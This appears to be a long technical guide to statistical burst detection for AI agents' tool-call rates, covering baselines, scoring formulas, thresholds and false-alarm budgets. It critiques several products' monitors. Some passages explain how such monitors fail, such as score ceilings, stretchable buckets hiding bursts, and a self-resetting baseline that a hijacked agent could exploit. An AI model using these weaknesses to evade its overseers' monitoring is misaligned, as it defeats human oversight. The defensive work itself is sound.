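For most agents, a rolling baseline of two to four weeks is a sensible default. It is easy to explain to whoever receives an alert, and the operator can correct it by deleting minutes from it.

### The gap before the tested minute

If the baseline keeps updating, the start of a burst can make the rest look normal. Suppose the baseline is always the previous twenty minutes, and the agent in the running example makes 12 exports a minute for three minutes in a row. The first minute scores 9.5. Adding that minute to the baseline raises the mean to 2.2 and the standard deviation to 2.53, so the second minute scores only 3.9. The third scores 2.8. With a limit of 4, the detector would raise an alert only for the first minute.

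Including the tested minute in its own baseline is worse still, because it caps the score. With 21 counts, the score cannot exceed 20/√21 ≈ 4.4, however many calls the agent makes.

The Early Aberration Reporting System, developed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, offers a well-documented way to avoid this. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for two of its methods, C1 and C2. Both calculate a z-score from a baseline of seven counts and raise an alarm when it exceeds 3. C1 uses the seven counts just before the one being tested, while C2 skips two and uses the seven before those. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls the two skipped days a "guard band". They are meant to keep the early rise of an outbreak out of the baseline.

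The benefit of a gap is clearest when a problem builds up. Suppose the agent's exports rise to 4, then 5, then 6 a minute. Without a gap, the third minute scores 3.0, because the first two have already raised the baseline. With a two-minute gap, it scores just over 4 and triggers an alert.

A two-minute gap between the baseline and the minute being scored is too short for most agents, since a runaway loop can last for hours. The gap matters less with a long baseline. If a two-week baseline includes an hour of 12 exports a minute, the score of another such minute falls only from 9.5 to about 8.4, but a full day at that rate would bring it below 4. Holding back each day's counts for another day is a reasonable precaution that gives someone time to investigate alerts before the counts enter the baseline.

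The operator should then remove confirmed incidents from the baseline but keep legitimate bursts. If the program deletes every minute that raised an alert, the baseline will understate how much the agent's call rate normally varies, and the same legitimate work will keep setting off alerts.

### New and short-lived agents

A new agent has no history, so some detectors wait before raising alerts. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation of a software package for running agents, describes a learning mode in which the detector records activity for 24 hours without raising alerts, on the grounds that most agent use follows a daily pattern. According to the documentation, the detector misses attacks during learning mode and inevitably raises false alarms for a few days afterwards. An agent that exists for less than a day would never leave learning mode.

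A detector doesn't need a learning period if the log predates it. When a customer switches on CloudTrail Insights for management events (operations that configure an account, such as creating a server), CloudTrail builds a baseline from the previous 28 days of those events, according to AWS's *Costs for Insights events*. The first alerts can still take up to 36 hours to arrive.

A more serious problem with waiting, which Denning pointed out in her 1987 paper, is that a learned profile gives no protection against a subject that behaves abnormally from the start. If an agent is misconfigured on its first day, or reads planted instructions in its first task, the detector will learn its bad behaviour as normal.

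The answer is to borrow from similar agents. For a new user, Javitz and Valdes suggested starting a volume measure at zero or near the average for similar users. An average isn't enough for a z-score, because the detector also has to allow for differences between agents. Suppose the agents in a group average 1.6 exports a minute, with a variance of 1.20 from minute to minute, and their individual means have a standard deviation of 1.5. The starting standard deviation for a new agent is then

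√(1.20 + 1.5²) ≈ 1.86

Twelve exports in its first minute score 5.6, which is lower than 9.5 but still high enough for an alert.

As data comes in, the detector can move gradually from the group's mean to the agent's own:

mean = (k × group mean + n × own mean) / (k + n)

Here *n* is the number of minutes observed, and *k* is the weight given to the group's history, in minutes. With a small *k*, the baseline adapts quickly to each agent, while a large *k* makes it harder for a misbehaving new agent to shift its own baseline. With *k* = 1,440, or one day, an agent that makes 12 exports a minute from the start has a baseline mean of 2.0 after an hour, 6.8 after a day and 10.7 after a week. By then, 12 exports a minute looks normal for this agent but still has a z-score of 5.6 against the group, so the group comparison should continue after the learning period ends.

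Using a group's baseline for a new agent works only if the group does similar work and most of its members behave properly. Ten copies with the same faulty instructions will have similar call rates, so none will stand out. For functions that can do serious damage, a fixed limit is safer until the agent has its own baseline.

Salesforce's example code handles accounts with too few days of history separately. For the rest, it calculates a z-score but sets it to 0 whenever the baseline standard deviation is zero. An account that had read exactly 50 rows every day would therefore score 0 on the day it read 5,000.

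Some systems create an agent for a single task and shut it down minutes later, so there is no point in profiling each agent. The baseline should be set for each type of agent, defined by its model, instructions and functions, and the natural comparison is the total number of calls per task. If agents of one type usually make 5 exports before they finish, a run with 60 is unusual even if the rate in each minute looks normal.

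### When to start again

An agent's operator usually knows to the minute when a new version went live, so they can easily reset the baseline at that point. Salesforce suggests resetting baselines when a user's role changes, or comparing the user's behaviour with what is normal for the new role. AWS recommends tracing anomalies to model and configuration updates and showing deployments on the same dashboard, but doesn't call for a reset.

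When a new model changes the normal call rate in either direction, the detector needs a new baseline, because waiting for a rolling baseline to catch up is risky. Suppose the old model made 1.6 exports a minute and the new one makes 4. Under the old baseline, the detector raises an alert at 6 calls in a minute, and if the calls arrive independently, about one minute in five will reach that number. Staff may learn to ignore the alerts before the baseline adapts. If the new model makes only 0.4 exports a minute, the drop triggers no alerts, and the limit of 6 is now fifteen times the normal rate.

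Replacing the model should trigger a baseline reset for every function, because a different model may take more or fewer steps to do the same work. A prompt change calls for a reset if it alters the agent's job or how it uses its functions, but correcting a spelling mistake doesn't. A new function has no history and can take calls away from older ones. For example, if the agent gets a function that exports ten records at once, the old baseline for export_record no longer applies.

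An agent's tools can change without a release by the operator. Errico and colleagues point out that almost all applications that connect agents to MCP servers enable new tools as soon as a server adds them, so an agent could gain a delete_repository tool without anyone approving it. The log should therefore record the available tools along with the agent's version, and a change in those tools should prompt a review.

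To avoid starting from nothing after a reset, the operator can run the new version on a sample of past tasks before release, using harmless test copies of the functions, and compare its calls per task with the old version's. If the numbers are close, the old baseline can replace the group baseline in the formula above, with a smaller *k* so that new data soon outweighs it. If they differ, the test runs provide a better starting point, although their timing may not match the real workload.

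Each reset also creates a period of weaker detection that an attacker could exploit, so only a recorded and approved change should trigger a reset. If the detector reset itself whenever the call rate moved to a new level, a hijacked agent could get a fresh baseline by exporting records for long enough.

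## Computing a score that suits small counts

Once the detector has a baseline, it can give each new minute a z-score. In the running example, twelve exports are so far above the baseline that almost any sensible formula would flag them. The choice of formula matters more for smaller bursts and for functions the agent rarely calls. A small mistake in the calculation can also hide a burst of any size.

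### Testing a minute against itself

The easiest mistake is to add the new minute to the baseline before scoring it. In the running example, this raises the mean from 1.6 to 2.10 and the standard deviation from 1.10 to 2.51, so the score falls from 9.5 to

z = (12 − 2.10) / 2.51 ≈ 3.9

A limit of 4 would then miss the burst.

The ceiling of about 4.4 mentioned in the previous section follows from the definition of the mean. Take n counts, including the tested one, and let d be the distance of the tested count above their mean. All the distances from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 distances must add up to −d. Their squares have the smallest possible total when they are all equal, at −d / (n − 1) each, which gives d² / (n − 1). The sum of all n squares is therefore at least

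d² + d² / (n − 1) = d² × n / (n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root shows that the standard deviation, s, is at least d√n / (n − 1). The score is d / s, so it can't exceed (n − 1) / √n, which is only 3.18 for 12 windows.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, credit this result to a 1988 paper by Shiffler. They point out that the popular rule of flagging scores above 3 can never flag anything in a set of ten values, because the maximum possible score is 2.85. They also show that two outliers can keep each other from being flagged. In a set of eight values between 2.1 and 2.6 plus an 8.2 and an 8.3, the two large values score only 1.87 and 1.91.

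A lower threshold can make up for including the one tested minute in the baseline, but leaving that minute out is simpler. With twenty earlier minutes, a score of 2.9 with the new minute included is equivalent to a score of 4 without it. Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, also includes the tested value and uses a critical value that depends on the number of values. But NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* recommends it only for a single outlier in roughly normal data, and a runaway loop can produce unusual counts in many minutes.

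### Two published implementations

Agent Assembly's *aa-gateway 0.0.1-beta.1*, an early version of a package that enforces rules on agents, makes this mistake. It divides the time between an agent's oldest and newest actions in the past hour into twelve equal buckets, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the counts in all twelve. A separate routine returns the count in the last bucket for the spike check, so the tested bucket is part of its own baseline.

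The code divides the squared distances by n instead of n − 1, which changes the ceiling to √(n − 1), or 3.32 for twelve buckets. Agent Assembly sets the default multiplier for spikes to 3.0 and pauses the agent when it detects a spike. If the check compares the last bucket with the mean plus three standard deviations, as the name of the setting suggests, only scores between 3.0 and 3.32 can raise an alert. To score 3.0, the last bucket has to be about 7.0 standard deviations above the mean of the other eleven. If those eleven had a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.10, an alert would take 10 calls instead of 5. A burst that fills the last two buckets equally can't score more than 2.24, so it would never raise an alert.

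The stretchable buckets can also hide a burst of calls. Suppose an agent does nothing for an hour and then makes 100 evenly spaced calls in ten seconds. The oldest action is now the first call of the burst, so the twelve buckets cover only those ten seconds. Each holds about 8 calls, and none stands out. The package has a separate limit of 50 identical calls in five minutes, but it counts calls as identical only if their arguments match, so it would catch a loop that keeps exporting the same record but not the export of 100 different customers. Buckets of a fixed length, with a baseline taken only from earlier buckets, would remove both problems.

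oxify_authz's *Anomaly Detection for Authorization*, a module for checking access to resources, also calculates a z-score, but not over time. It compares how often a user or program has accessed one resource in total with the totals for the other resources it has used. The tested resource is part of the average, and the code again divides by n. With seven resources or fewer, the score can't exceed √6 ≈ 2.45, which is below the default threshold of 2.5.

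When an agent uses more resources, the module can flag normal work. An agent that has read one database 900 times and eight other resources 10 times each gets a score of 2.83 for the database, so every further read raises an alert. A burst of accesses affects this score only by adding to a running total. The module instead guards against bursts with a fixed limit of 100 accesses a minute. Readers who see "z-score" in a product's description may therefore want to check which counts the code compares.

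### Rare calls

Even a correctly calculated z-score can mislead when calls are rare. Suppose the agent also has delete_record, which it calls independently at a steady rate of 0.2 times a minute, or once every five minutes on average. Counts of such events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly x calls is

P(x) = e^(−μ) × μ^x / x!

where μ is the mean, e is about 2.718, and x! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x (0! counts as 1). The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is √0.2 ≈ 0.447. A minute with two deletions scores

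z = (2 − 0.2) / 0.447 ≈ 4.0

In a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 1 value in 32,000 scores above 4. Two or more deletions occur in 1.75% of minutes, or about 25 minutes a day.

| Deletions in the minute | z-score | Share of minutes with at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.75% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 0.11% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 0.006% |

Chebyshev's inequality, which Denning relied on, still holds. It allows up to 6.25% of values to be four or more standard deviations from the mean, so it puts only a loose limit on the false alarm rate.

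The bell curve fits badly because a count can't be negative or fractional. At a mean of 0.2, most minutes have no calls and the rest form a long tail on one side. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) says of the seven-count rule from disease surveillance that the normal assumption is likely to be inaccurate for counts below 5 to 10, and that some epidemiologists will probably regard this objection as statistical nitpicking. The objection matters for delete_record because the bell curve predicts one false alarm every three weeks when there would actually be 25 a day.

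A short baseline makes high scores more common too, because the mean and standard deviation are estimates. Even if the counts were independent and normally distributed, a score based on seven earlier counts would exceed 3 about 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.13% if the true mean and standard deviation were known.

### Tail probabilities

A better score for small counts is the tail probability, which is the chance of seeing the new count or a higher one if the agent is behaving as usual. For two deletions, this is one minus the chance of none or one:

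1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.0175

A low probability now means an unusual minute, so the detector raises an alert when the score falls below a limit. The same limit has roughly the same meaning for every function, which isn't true of a limit on the z-score. In the running example, a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.6 gives 12 or more exports a probability of about 1 in 7 million. Six is the smallest count with a z-score above 4, and the probability of six or more exports is 0.6%.

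Dashboards and alert rules often require a z-score, so the program can convert the probability into the z-score that would be equally rare in a normal distribution. Two deletions then score 2.1 instead of 4.0, and twelve exports score 5.1 instead of 9.5.

Programmers often make an off-by-one error here. The survival function in many statistics libraries returns the chance of more than x calls, so the program has to pass it x − 1 to get the chance of x or more. For the two deletions, passing 2 instead of 1 would return 0.11%, about one-fifteenth of the correct value.

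### Counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows

The Poisson distribution assumes that calls arrive independently at a constant rate, and agents often break that assumption. If each decision by the model produces four parallel exports, the counts are multiples of four, and their variance is four times their mean even when the decisions are independent. Changes in workload also raise the variance above the mean. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are called overdispersed.

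The test for overdispersion divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the mean. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the result should be close to n − 1. For the twenty export counts, it is 22.80 / 1.6 = 14.25, compared with an expected 19. Poisson counts would give a result above 30.1 in about 5% of such baselines, based on the chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. The export counts show no sign of overdispersion, although twenty minutes are too few to rule out a moderate amount.

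With a long baseline, the ratio of variance to mean is more informative than the test. With a week of one-minute counts, even a ratio of 1.05 would be statistically significant, but an excess that small hardly changes the probabilities. A large ratio often means that the baseline mixes tasks. The agent in the previous section that alternated between look-up and batch work had a pooled ratio of 73.96 / 4.8 ≈ 15, although the ratio within each task was below 1. Splitting that baseline by task solves the problem better than any change to the formula.

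For overdispersion that remains after splitting, the usual choice is the negative binomial distribution. It describes Poisson counts whose underlying rate itself varies from minute to minute (according to a gamma distribution), and its variance is

μ + μ² / r

The parameter r controls the extra variation. A small r means clumpy counts, and as r grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. An operator can estimate it from the baseline:

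r = μ² / (variance − μ)

The probabilities then follow one after another:

P(0) = (r / (r + μ))^r

P(x) = P(x − 1) × (r + x − 1) / x × μ / (r + μ)

Suppose a second agent also averages 1.6 exports a minute, but with a variance of 4.8. Then r = 2.56 / 3.2 = 0.8, and large counts are far more common than under a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

| Exports in the minute | Chance of at least that many, Poisson | Chance of at least that many, negative binomial |
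|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| 9 | 0.005% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 0.00001% | 0.5% |

This agent has a minute with 12 exports about seven times a day. Even with the right standard deviation, the plain z-score for such a minute is (12 − 1.6) / 2.19 ≈ 4.7, which would make it a one-in-a-million event under a bell curve.

Disease surveillance has used such models for years. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes a software package with more than a dozen detection algorithms for counts, including one based on the negative binomial distribution. The distribution may not fit agents' call counts as well, but an operator can check by comparing the predicted and actual shares of high counts in weeks of data that weren't used to estimate r.

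### The square-root shortcut

Where tail probabilities are awkward to compute, such as in a simple database query, taking square roots first makes the plain z-score more accurate. The standard deviation of a Poisson count grows with its mean, but the standard deviation of its square root stays close to 0.5 once the mean is above a few calls. The score is therefore

2 × (√x − √μ)

Suppose the agent's searches per minute follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. A minute with 25 searches has a plain z-score of 4.7, and converting that to a probability with a bell curve underestimates the chance of 25 or more searches by a factor of about 44. The square-root score is 3.7, which overestimates the chance by a factor of about 2.5. For two deletions in a minute at a mean of 0.2, the square-root score is 1.9, which implies that 2.7% of minutes have two or more deletions. The true figure is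 1.75%.

For overdispersed counts, the score also needs dividing by the square root of the variance-to-mean ratio. That ratio is 3 for the clumpy agent, so twelve exports in a minute score 4.40 / √3 ≈ 2.5. Under a normal distribution, about 0.6% of minutes would score at least that high, which is close to the 0.5% in the table, though the two won't always match this well.

### Past bursts in the baseline

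All these scores use the mean, the variance or both, so an old burst left in the baseline can hide a new one. Suppose the busiest of the twenty baseline minutes had 40 exports instead of 4. The mean would be 3.4 and the standard deviation 8.67, and a new minute with 12 exports would have a z-score of only 0.99.

The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median, the middle value, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the counts from their own median. In the original twenty counts, the tenth value in order is 1 and the eleventh is 2, so the median is 1.5. Thirteen counts are 0.5 away from it, which makes the MAD 0.5. Iglewicz and Hoaglin define the score as

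0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

and suggest flagging values that score above 3.5 in either direction. Twelve exports score 0.6745 × 10.5 / 0.5 ≈ 14.2. The score stays the same if the busiest minute had 40 exports, because moving one extreme value further out changes neither median.

The constant 0.6745 puts the score on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. In a normal distribution, half the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so dividing the MAD by 0.6745, or multiplying it by 1.4826, estimates the standard deviation. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) notes that other distributions need a different factor. It also gives the main argument for the median, which is that the median tolerates anomalies in up to half the data, while a single anomaly can distort the mean by any amount.

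Leaving out the constant makes a detector more sensitive than its settings suggest. PromptGate's *Anomaly Alerts*, the documentation of a gateway that logs requests and tokens, sets the limit at the median plus 3.5 times the MAD, calculated from seven days of five-minute counts. This limit is equivalent to a robust z-score of 2.36. For the twenty export counts, the formula gives a limit of 3.25 and flags the ordinary minute with 4 calls. hyperfine, a tool that measures how long programs take to run, includes the constant but flags only values ten estimated standard deviations from the median, so among the export counts it would flag a minute only if it had at least 9 calls.

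The evidence for the customary cut-off of 3.5 is limited. Iglewicz and Hoaglin chose it after simulating 10,000 normal samples of each of three sizes. For samples of 20, a cut-off of 3.26 gave a false-flag rate of 10%, and 3.78 gave 5%. They label these rates as shares of observations, but rates that high only make sense as shares of samples with at least one flagged value. The simulations also used normal data rather than small counts, and tested values within a sample rather than a new value against an old baseline.

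The robust score works worst on small counts. Five exports in a minute score 4.7, well above the cut-off, although an agent whose calls follow a Poisson distribution with the same mean makes five or more in 2.4% of minutes. The MAD of whole-number counts also changes in steps. If one of the baseline minutes with 1 call had contained 2, the median would be 2, the MAD would double to 1, and five exports would score only 2.0. A longer baseline makes such a jump less likely, but the MAD still changes in steps.

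Resistance to old bursts is also a drawback, because rare legitimate work affects the median and MAD as little as attacks do. The mixed-task agent from the previous section has a pooled median of 2 and a MAD of 1, so an average batch minute scores 18.9. Splitting the baseline by task is therefore more important with a robust score.

### When the MAD is zero

If more than half the baseline counts are the same, the MAD is zero and the robust score requires dividing by zero. This is normal for rare functions. A Poisson count with a mean below 0.69 is zero in more than half of all minutes, so delete_record has a median and MAD of zero.

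Salesforce's example code returns a score of zero when the ordinary standard deviation is zero. Doing the same when the MAD is zero switches off detection for the functions whose normal use is most regular, while treating the score as infinite flags every deletion. To avoid both problems, the program divides by 1.4826 × MAD or by a fixed minimum deviation, whichever is larger. With a minimum of one call, two deletions score 2 and five score 5.

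An operator can also set a minimum count, so that a minute with fewer than, say, 5 exports never raises an alert, whatever its score. This makes sense for functions where a few calls do little harm. For a function that deletes a whole database, the minimum should be 1, and requiring approval for each call protects the database better than any score.

The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the counts, can replace the MAD in some cases. For Poisson counts with a mean between 0.29 and 0.69, the MAD is zero but the interquartile range is 1. Below 0.29, both are zero. Longer windows help more. Deletions average 12 per hour, which is enough for any of the scores in this section, but a burst may be over long before the hour ends.

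### Multiples of the average

Some products skip the standard deviation and compare the new count with a multiple of the average. NabaOS raises an alert when an agent's tool calls in the current hour exceed three times its rolling hourly average; its example is 18 calls against an average of 5. Aegis's default, given in *Anomaly Detection*, is five times the average rate for each type of action. According to *Behavioural anomaly* in its documentation, grith also uses five times the average, measured over 30 seconds within a session, and waits until the session has made 200 calls.

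Most people understand "3.6 times the usual rate" more easily than a z-score, but how rare a given ratio is depends on the size of the average. The table shows this for Poisson counts, using the threshold "more than three times the average".

| Average calls per window | Calls needed for an alert | z-score of that count | Share of windows that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.9% |
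| 5 | 16 | 4.9 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 31 | 6.6 | 0.000008% |

The rule is far too sensitive for rare calls and not sensitive enough for frequent ones. At an average of 100 calls, a jump to 200 has a z-score of 10 but raises no alert because it is only twice the average. Waiting for 200 calls, as grith does, makes the average more accurate but doesn't fix this. The severity levels in NabaOS have the same problem. They treat anything above nine times the average as critical, so if an agent averages one call every ten hours, a single call is critical because it is ten times the hourly average.

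Ratios work well for busy agents with strongly overdispersed counts. When μ is large compared with r, the standard deviation of a negative binomial count is roughly μ / √r, a fixed fraction of the mean. If that fraction is one half, a count of three times the average always has a z-score of 4, so flagging counts above either threshold gives the same result.

Aegis adds a fixed limit of 10 actions in 60 seconds. An agent whose searches follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 per minute would exceed that limit in about 42% of minutes. A fixed limit makes sense when it reflects how much damage a function can do, but one default can't fit every function.

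### Which score to use

| Kind of count | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean below about 10, variance close to the mean | Poisson tail probability |
| Variance well above the mean, even after splitting by task | Negative binomial tail probability |
| Mean above about 10, roughly bell-shaped | Plain z-score against earlier windows only |
| Poisson-like counts, but no statistics library available | Square-root score |
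| Old bursts in the baseline that nobody has identified | Robust z-score with a minimum deviation |
| Standard deviation a fixed fraction of a large mean | Multiple of the average |
| Function that the agent should almost never call | Fixed limit or approval for each call |

For most functions, a single routine based on tail probabilities is enough:

```
score(count, baseline):          # earlier windows only
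    n = number of windows in baseline
    mean = max(sum of baseline, 0.5) / n
    variance = sample variance of baseline

    if variance > mean:
        r = mean^2 / (variance - mean)
        return negative binomial chance of count or more, given mean and r
    else:
        return Poisson chance of count or more, given mean

alert if count >= minimum_count and score < limit
```

The routine doesn't need a separate test for overdispersion, because a variance only slightly above the mean gives a very large r and nearly the same result as the Poisson distribution. The 0.5 keeps the mean above zero for functions that the agent has never called. With a mean of zero, any call would have a probability of zero, whereas half a call spread over the minutes in a week gives the first call a probability of about 1 in 20,000.

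With the twenty export counts as the baseline, the routine returns 2.4% for a minute with 5 exports and about 1 in 7 million for a minute with 12.

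## Setting the threshold and estimating false alarms

The scoring routine raises an alert when a minute's tail probability falls below a set limit. A minute with 5 exports has a tail probability of 2.4%, so with a limit of 3% the agent in the running example would set off about 34 alerts on an ordinary day. With a limit of one in a million, even a minute with 10 exports would not raise an alert. Before choosing a limit, an operator has to estimate how many false alarms it would produce and how many alerts the staff can investigate.

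### What a threshold of 3 promises

A threshold of 3 standard deviations above the mean is a common starting point because only 0.135% of values in a normal distribution, or about 1 in 740, exceed it. For one function counted every minute, that means roughly two false alarms a day.

If we can't assume that call rates are normally distributed, the guarantee is much weaker. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of values can lie *d* or more standard deviations from the mean. This follows from the definition of variance as the average squared distance from the mean. If a share *p* of the windows lie at least *d* standard deviations away, they contribute at least p × d² times the variance to that average, so p × d² can't exceed 1. For a threshold of 3, the limit is 1/9, or 11.1%.

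A burst detector flags only high counts, so a one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, gives a slightly lower limit of 1 / (1 + d²).

| Threshold | Share above it, normal distribution | Alerts per function per day | Largest share any distribution allows | Alerts per function per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 33 | 20% | 288 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 1.9 | 10% | 144 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.05 | 5.9% | 85 |
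| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0004 | 3.8% | 55 |

Agents can come close to the worst case. Suppose an agent makes ten calls in one minute out of every 18 and is idle in the other 17. The busy minutes score 4.12, so a threshold of 4 produces 80 alerts a day from regular work. Both inequalities also require the true mean and standard deviation, but a short baseline gives only estimates of them.

### From rates to workload

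Suppose a company runs 200 agents with 15 functions each and scores every function every minute. That makes

200 × 15 × 1,440 = 4,320,000

tests a day. At the normal rate of 0.135%, a threshold of 3 produces about 5,800 false alarms a day. A threshold of 4 would produce 137, and a threshold of 5 about one.

Those last two figures are too optimistic for functions with small counts. For example, the rarely called delete_record produces about 25 alerts a day by itself. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 doesn't reduce that number, because two deletions score just over 4. If each of the 200 agents has one such function, those functions alone produce about 5,000 alerts a day at a threshold of 4.

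A call-rate detector would add to the alerts that security teams already handle. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI use in security teams, cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and nearly 1,000 in the largest. It also cites reports of well over ten thousand and notes that no standard benchmark exists, so these numbers are only a rough guide. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for investigating attacks, reports that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still need manual work after filtering and deduplication.

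### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To have at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm in a day, the company would need a limit of

0.05 / 4,320,000 ≈ 0.000000012

on each tail probability. This is known as the Bonferroni correction, and it is equivalent to a z-score of about 5.6 under a normal distribution. It is too strict here. Twelve exports in a minute have a probability of about 0.000000135, so the detector would ignore the burst in the running example and wait for a minute with 14.

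Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, argue that a long-running monitor shouldn't try to avoid every false alarm, because over enough tests one is almost certain. They prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe this rate as the share of investigation effort that is wasted, which is close to what an operator cares about.

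The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to limit the share of flags that are false alarms. It sorts the *m* tail probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most k × q / m, where *q* is the target share of false alarms. It then flags the *k* smallest probabilities. With a target of 10% and a day's 4.32 million tests, a single burst needs a probability below 0.000000023, so one minute with 12 exports is still not flagged. If the agent keeps exporting at that rate for six minutes, the sixth smallest probability can be as high as 0.000000139, and all six minutes are flagged.

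The procedure needs all the probabilities before it can flag any, so it suits a daily report better than a live alert. Running it separately on each minute's 3,000 tests would produce alerts sooner but raise many more false alarms. When nothing is wrong, every alert is false, so a 10% target allows false alarms in up to one minute in ten, or 144 minutes a day.

Online versions decide on each test as it arrives. Each test uses up part of a limited allowance for false alarms, and each alert restores some of it. Rebjock and colleagues note that if no alerts occur for a long time, the p-value limit for an alert shrinks towards zero and the detector stops finding anomalies. They gradually reduce the influence of past decisions, which keeps the limit above a fixed minimum. They also acknowledge that rarer anomalies are harder to tell from extreme normal values, a problem that remains whichever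 procedure the operator uses.

### Starting from an alert budget

It is usually easier to decide how many false alarms the staff can handle and work backwards. With a budget of 20 a day, the limit on each tail probability is

20 / 4,320,000 ≈ 0.0000046

For the agent in the running example, this means an alert at 11 exports in a minute. The clumpy agent from the previous section, which has the same mean but a variance of 4.8, would trigger one at 29. A z-score threshold of 4, using the standard deviations measured from their baselines (about 1.10 and 2.19), would have flagged the two agents at 6 and 11 exports.

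A probability this small depends heavily on the assumed distribution, and one function's history is too short to check that assumption. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain how to calculate a probability from past data alone. The detector counts how many reference scores are at least as high as the new one, adds one, and divides by the number of reference scores plus one. With a week of one-minute counts, the smallest possible result is 1 in 10,081. Even if the detector flagged a minute only when its score was higher than every score from the past week, the company could get about 430 false alarms a day. The calculation also assumes that the order of the minutes carries no information, which isn't true of an agent with busy and quiet hours.

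The company can estimate how often more extreme scores occur by pooling scores across its functions. Four weeks of logs contain 121 million tests. The operator replays the logs through the detector, scoring each minute against earlier data only, and picks the limit that would have produced 560 alerts, or 20 a day. This total includes any real incidents in the logs, so the number of false alarms will be a little lower.

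*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), which looks for early signs of failing graphics processors, uses a similar rule that alerts on the top 1% of scores. This makes detectors easy to compare because they all raise about the same number of alerts. For the company here, though, 1% would mean 43,200 alerts a day, so the budget should be a number of alerts rather than a percentage.

Some agents can produce far more false alarms than others even when the total stays within budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read a language model's internal activity, defines the best threshold as the one that catches the most problems within a false-alarm budget, but warns that meeting the budget on average doesn't mean meeting it for each group. One badly fitted baseline could use up all 20 alerts, so the replay should also list alerts by agent and function.

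The replay can also show how sensitive the number of alerts is to the threshold. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) tested a wide range of thresholds on data from cloud systems. False alarms rose sharply at the low end, and the paper used a threshold from a range where the overall performance score was stable. If a slightly lower threshold would double the number of alerts, a small change in traffic could do the same.

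A daily alert budget should determine the threshold, not cut off the queue once the limit is reached. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion-detection research, replayed old attack data with a rolling limit on the number of alerts. In one dataset, a limit of ten discarded both alerts that pointed to the attack because earlier alerts had filled the queue. In another, a limit of ten kept both attacks, but a limit of five lost both. These are only two cases, but they show that a limit that keeps the earliest alerts can discard those that point to real attacks.

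### The base-rate problem

A manageable number of alerts can still be nearly all false. Suppose one window in 100,000 is bad, and the detector flags 90% of bad windows and 0.1% of good ones. On an average day, the company has about 43 bad windows and catches 39 of them. It also gets about 4,320 false alarms. Precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is therefore

39 / (39 + 4,320) ≈ 0.9%

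Catching every bad window would raise precision only to 1.0%. Reducing the false alarm rate makes far more difference.

| Share of good windows flagged | False alarms a day | Precision if 90% of bad windows are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43,200 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 4,320 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 432 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 43 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 4 | 90% |

A higher threshold also catches fewer bad windows. If the detector caught only 45% of them at the 0.001% false-alarm rate, precision would be 31%, still far better than 0.9%.

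*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer networks. Its example is a small site that has 1,000,000 audit records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them bad. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would no longer care about them.

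He acknowledged that his numbers of intrusions were assumptions, and the figure of one bad window in 100,000 used here is also an assumption. He based his view of how operators react on research in plants such as power stations and paper mills, where most people stopped trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. He found no such experiments in computer security. The arithmetic is still valid, and an operator can repeat it with several guesses for the base rate.

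Precision in published tests of agent monitors also depends on how common failures are in the test set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed agent runs, but 87% of the runs in its test set were failures. The paper calculates that if the detector flagged one good run in ten, its precision would be 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% fail. It recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

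Low precision can be acceptable if a missed problem does enough harm. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which a false alarm takes one minute of work, a missed intrusion causes ten minutes of downtime, and 1% of cases are incidents. It uses these figures to derive an alert threshold of 0.91 on the estimated probability of an incident. But if that probability already takes the 1% into account, the formula includes it twice. In that case, investigating is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

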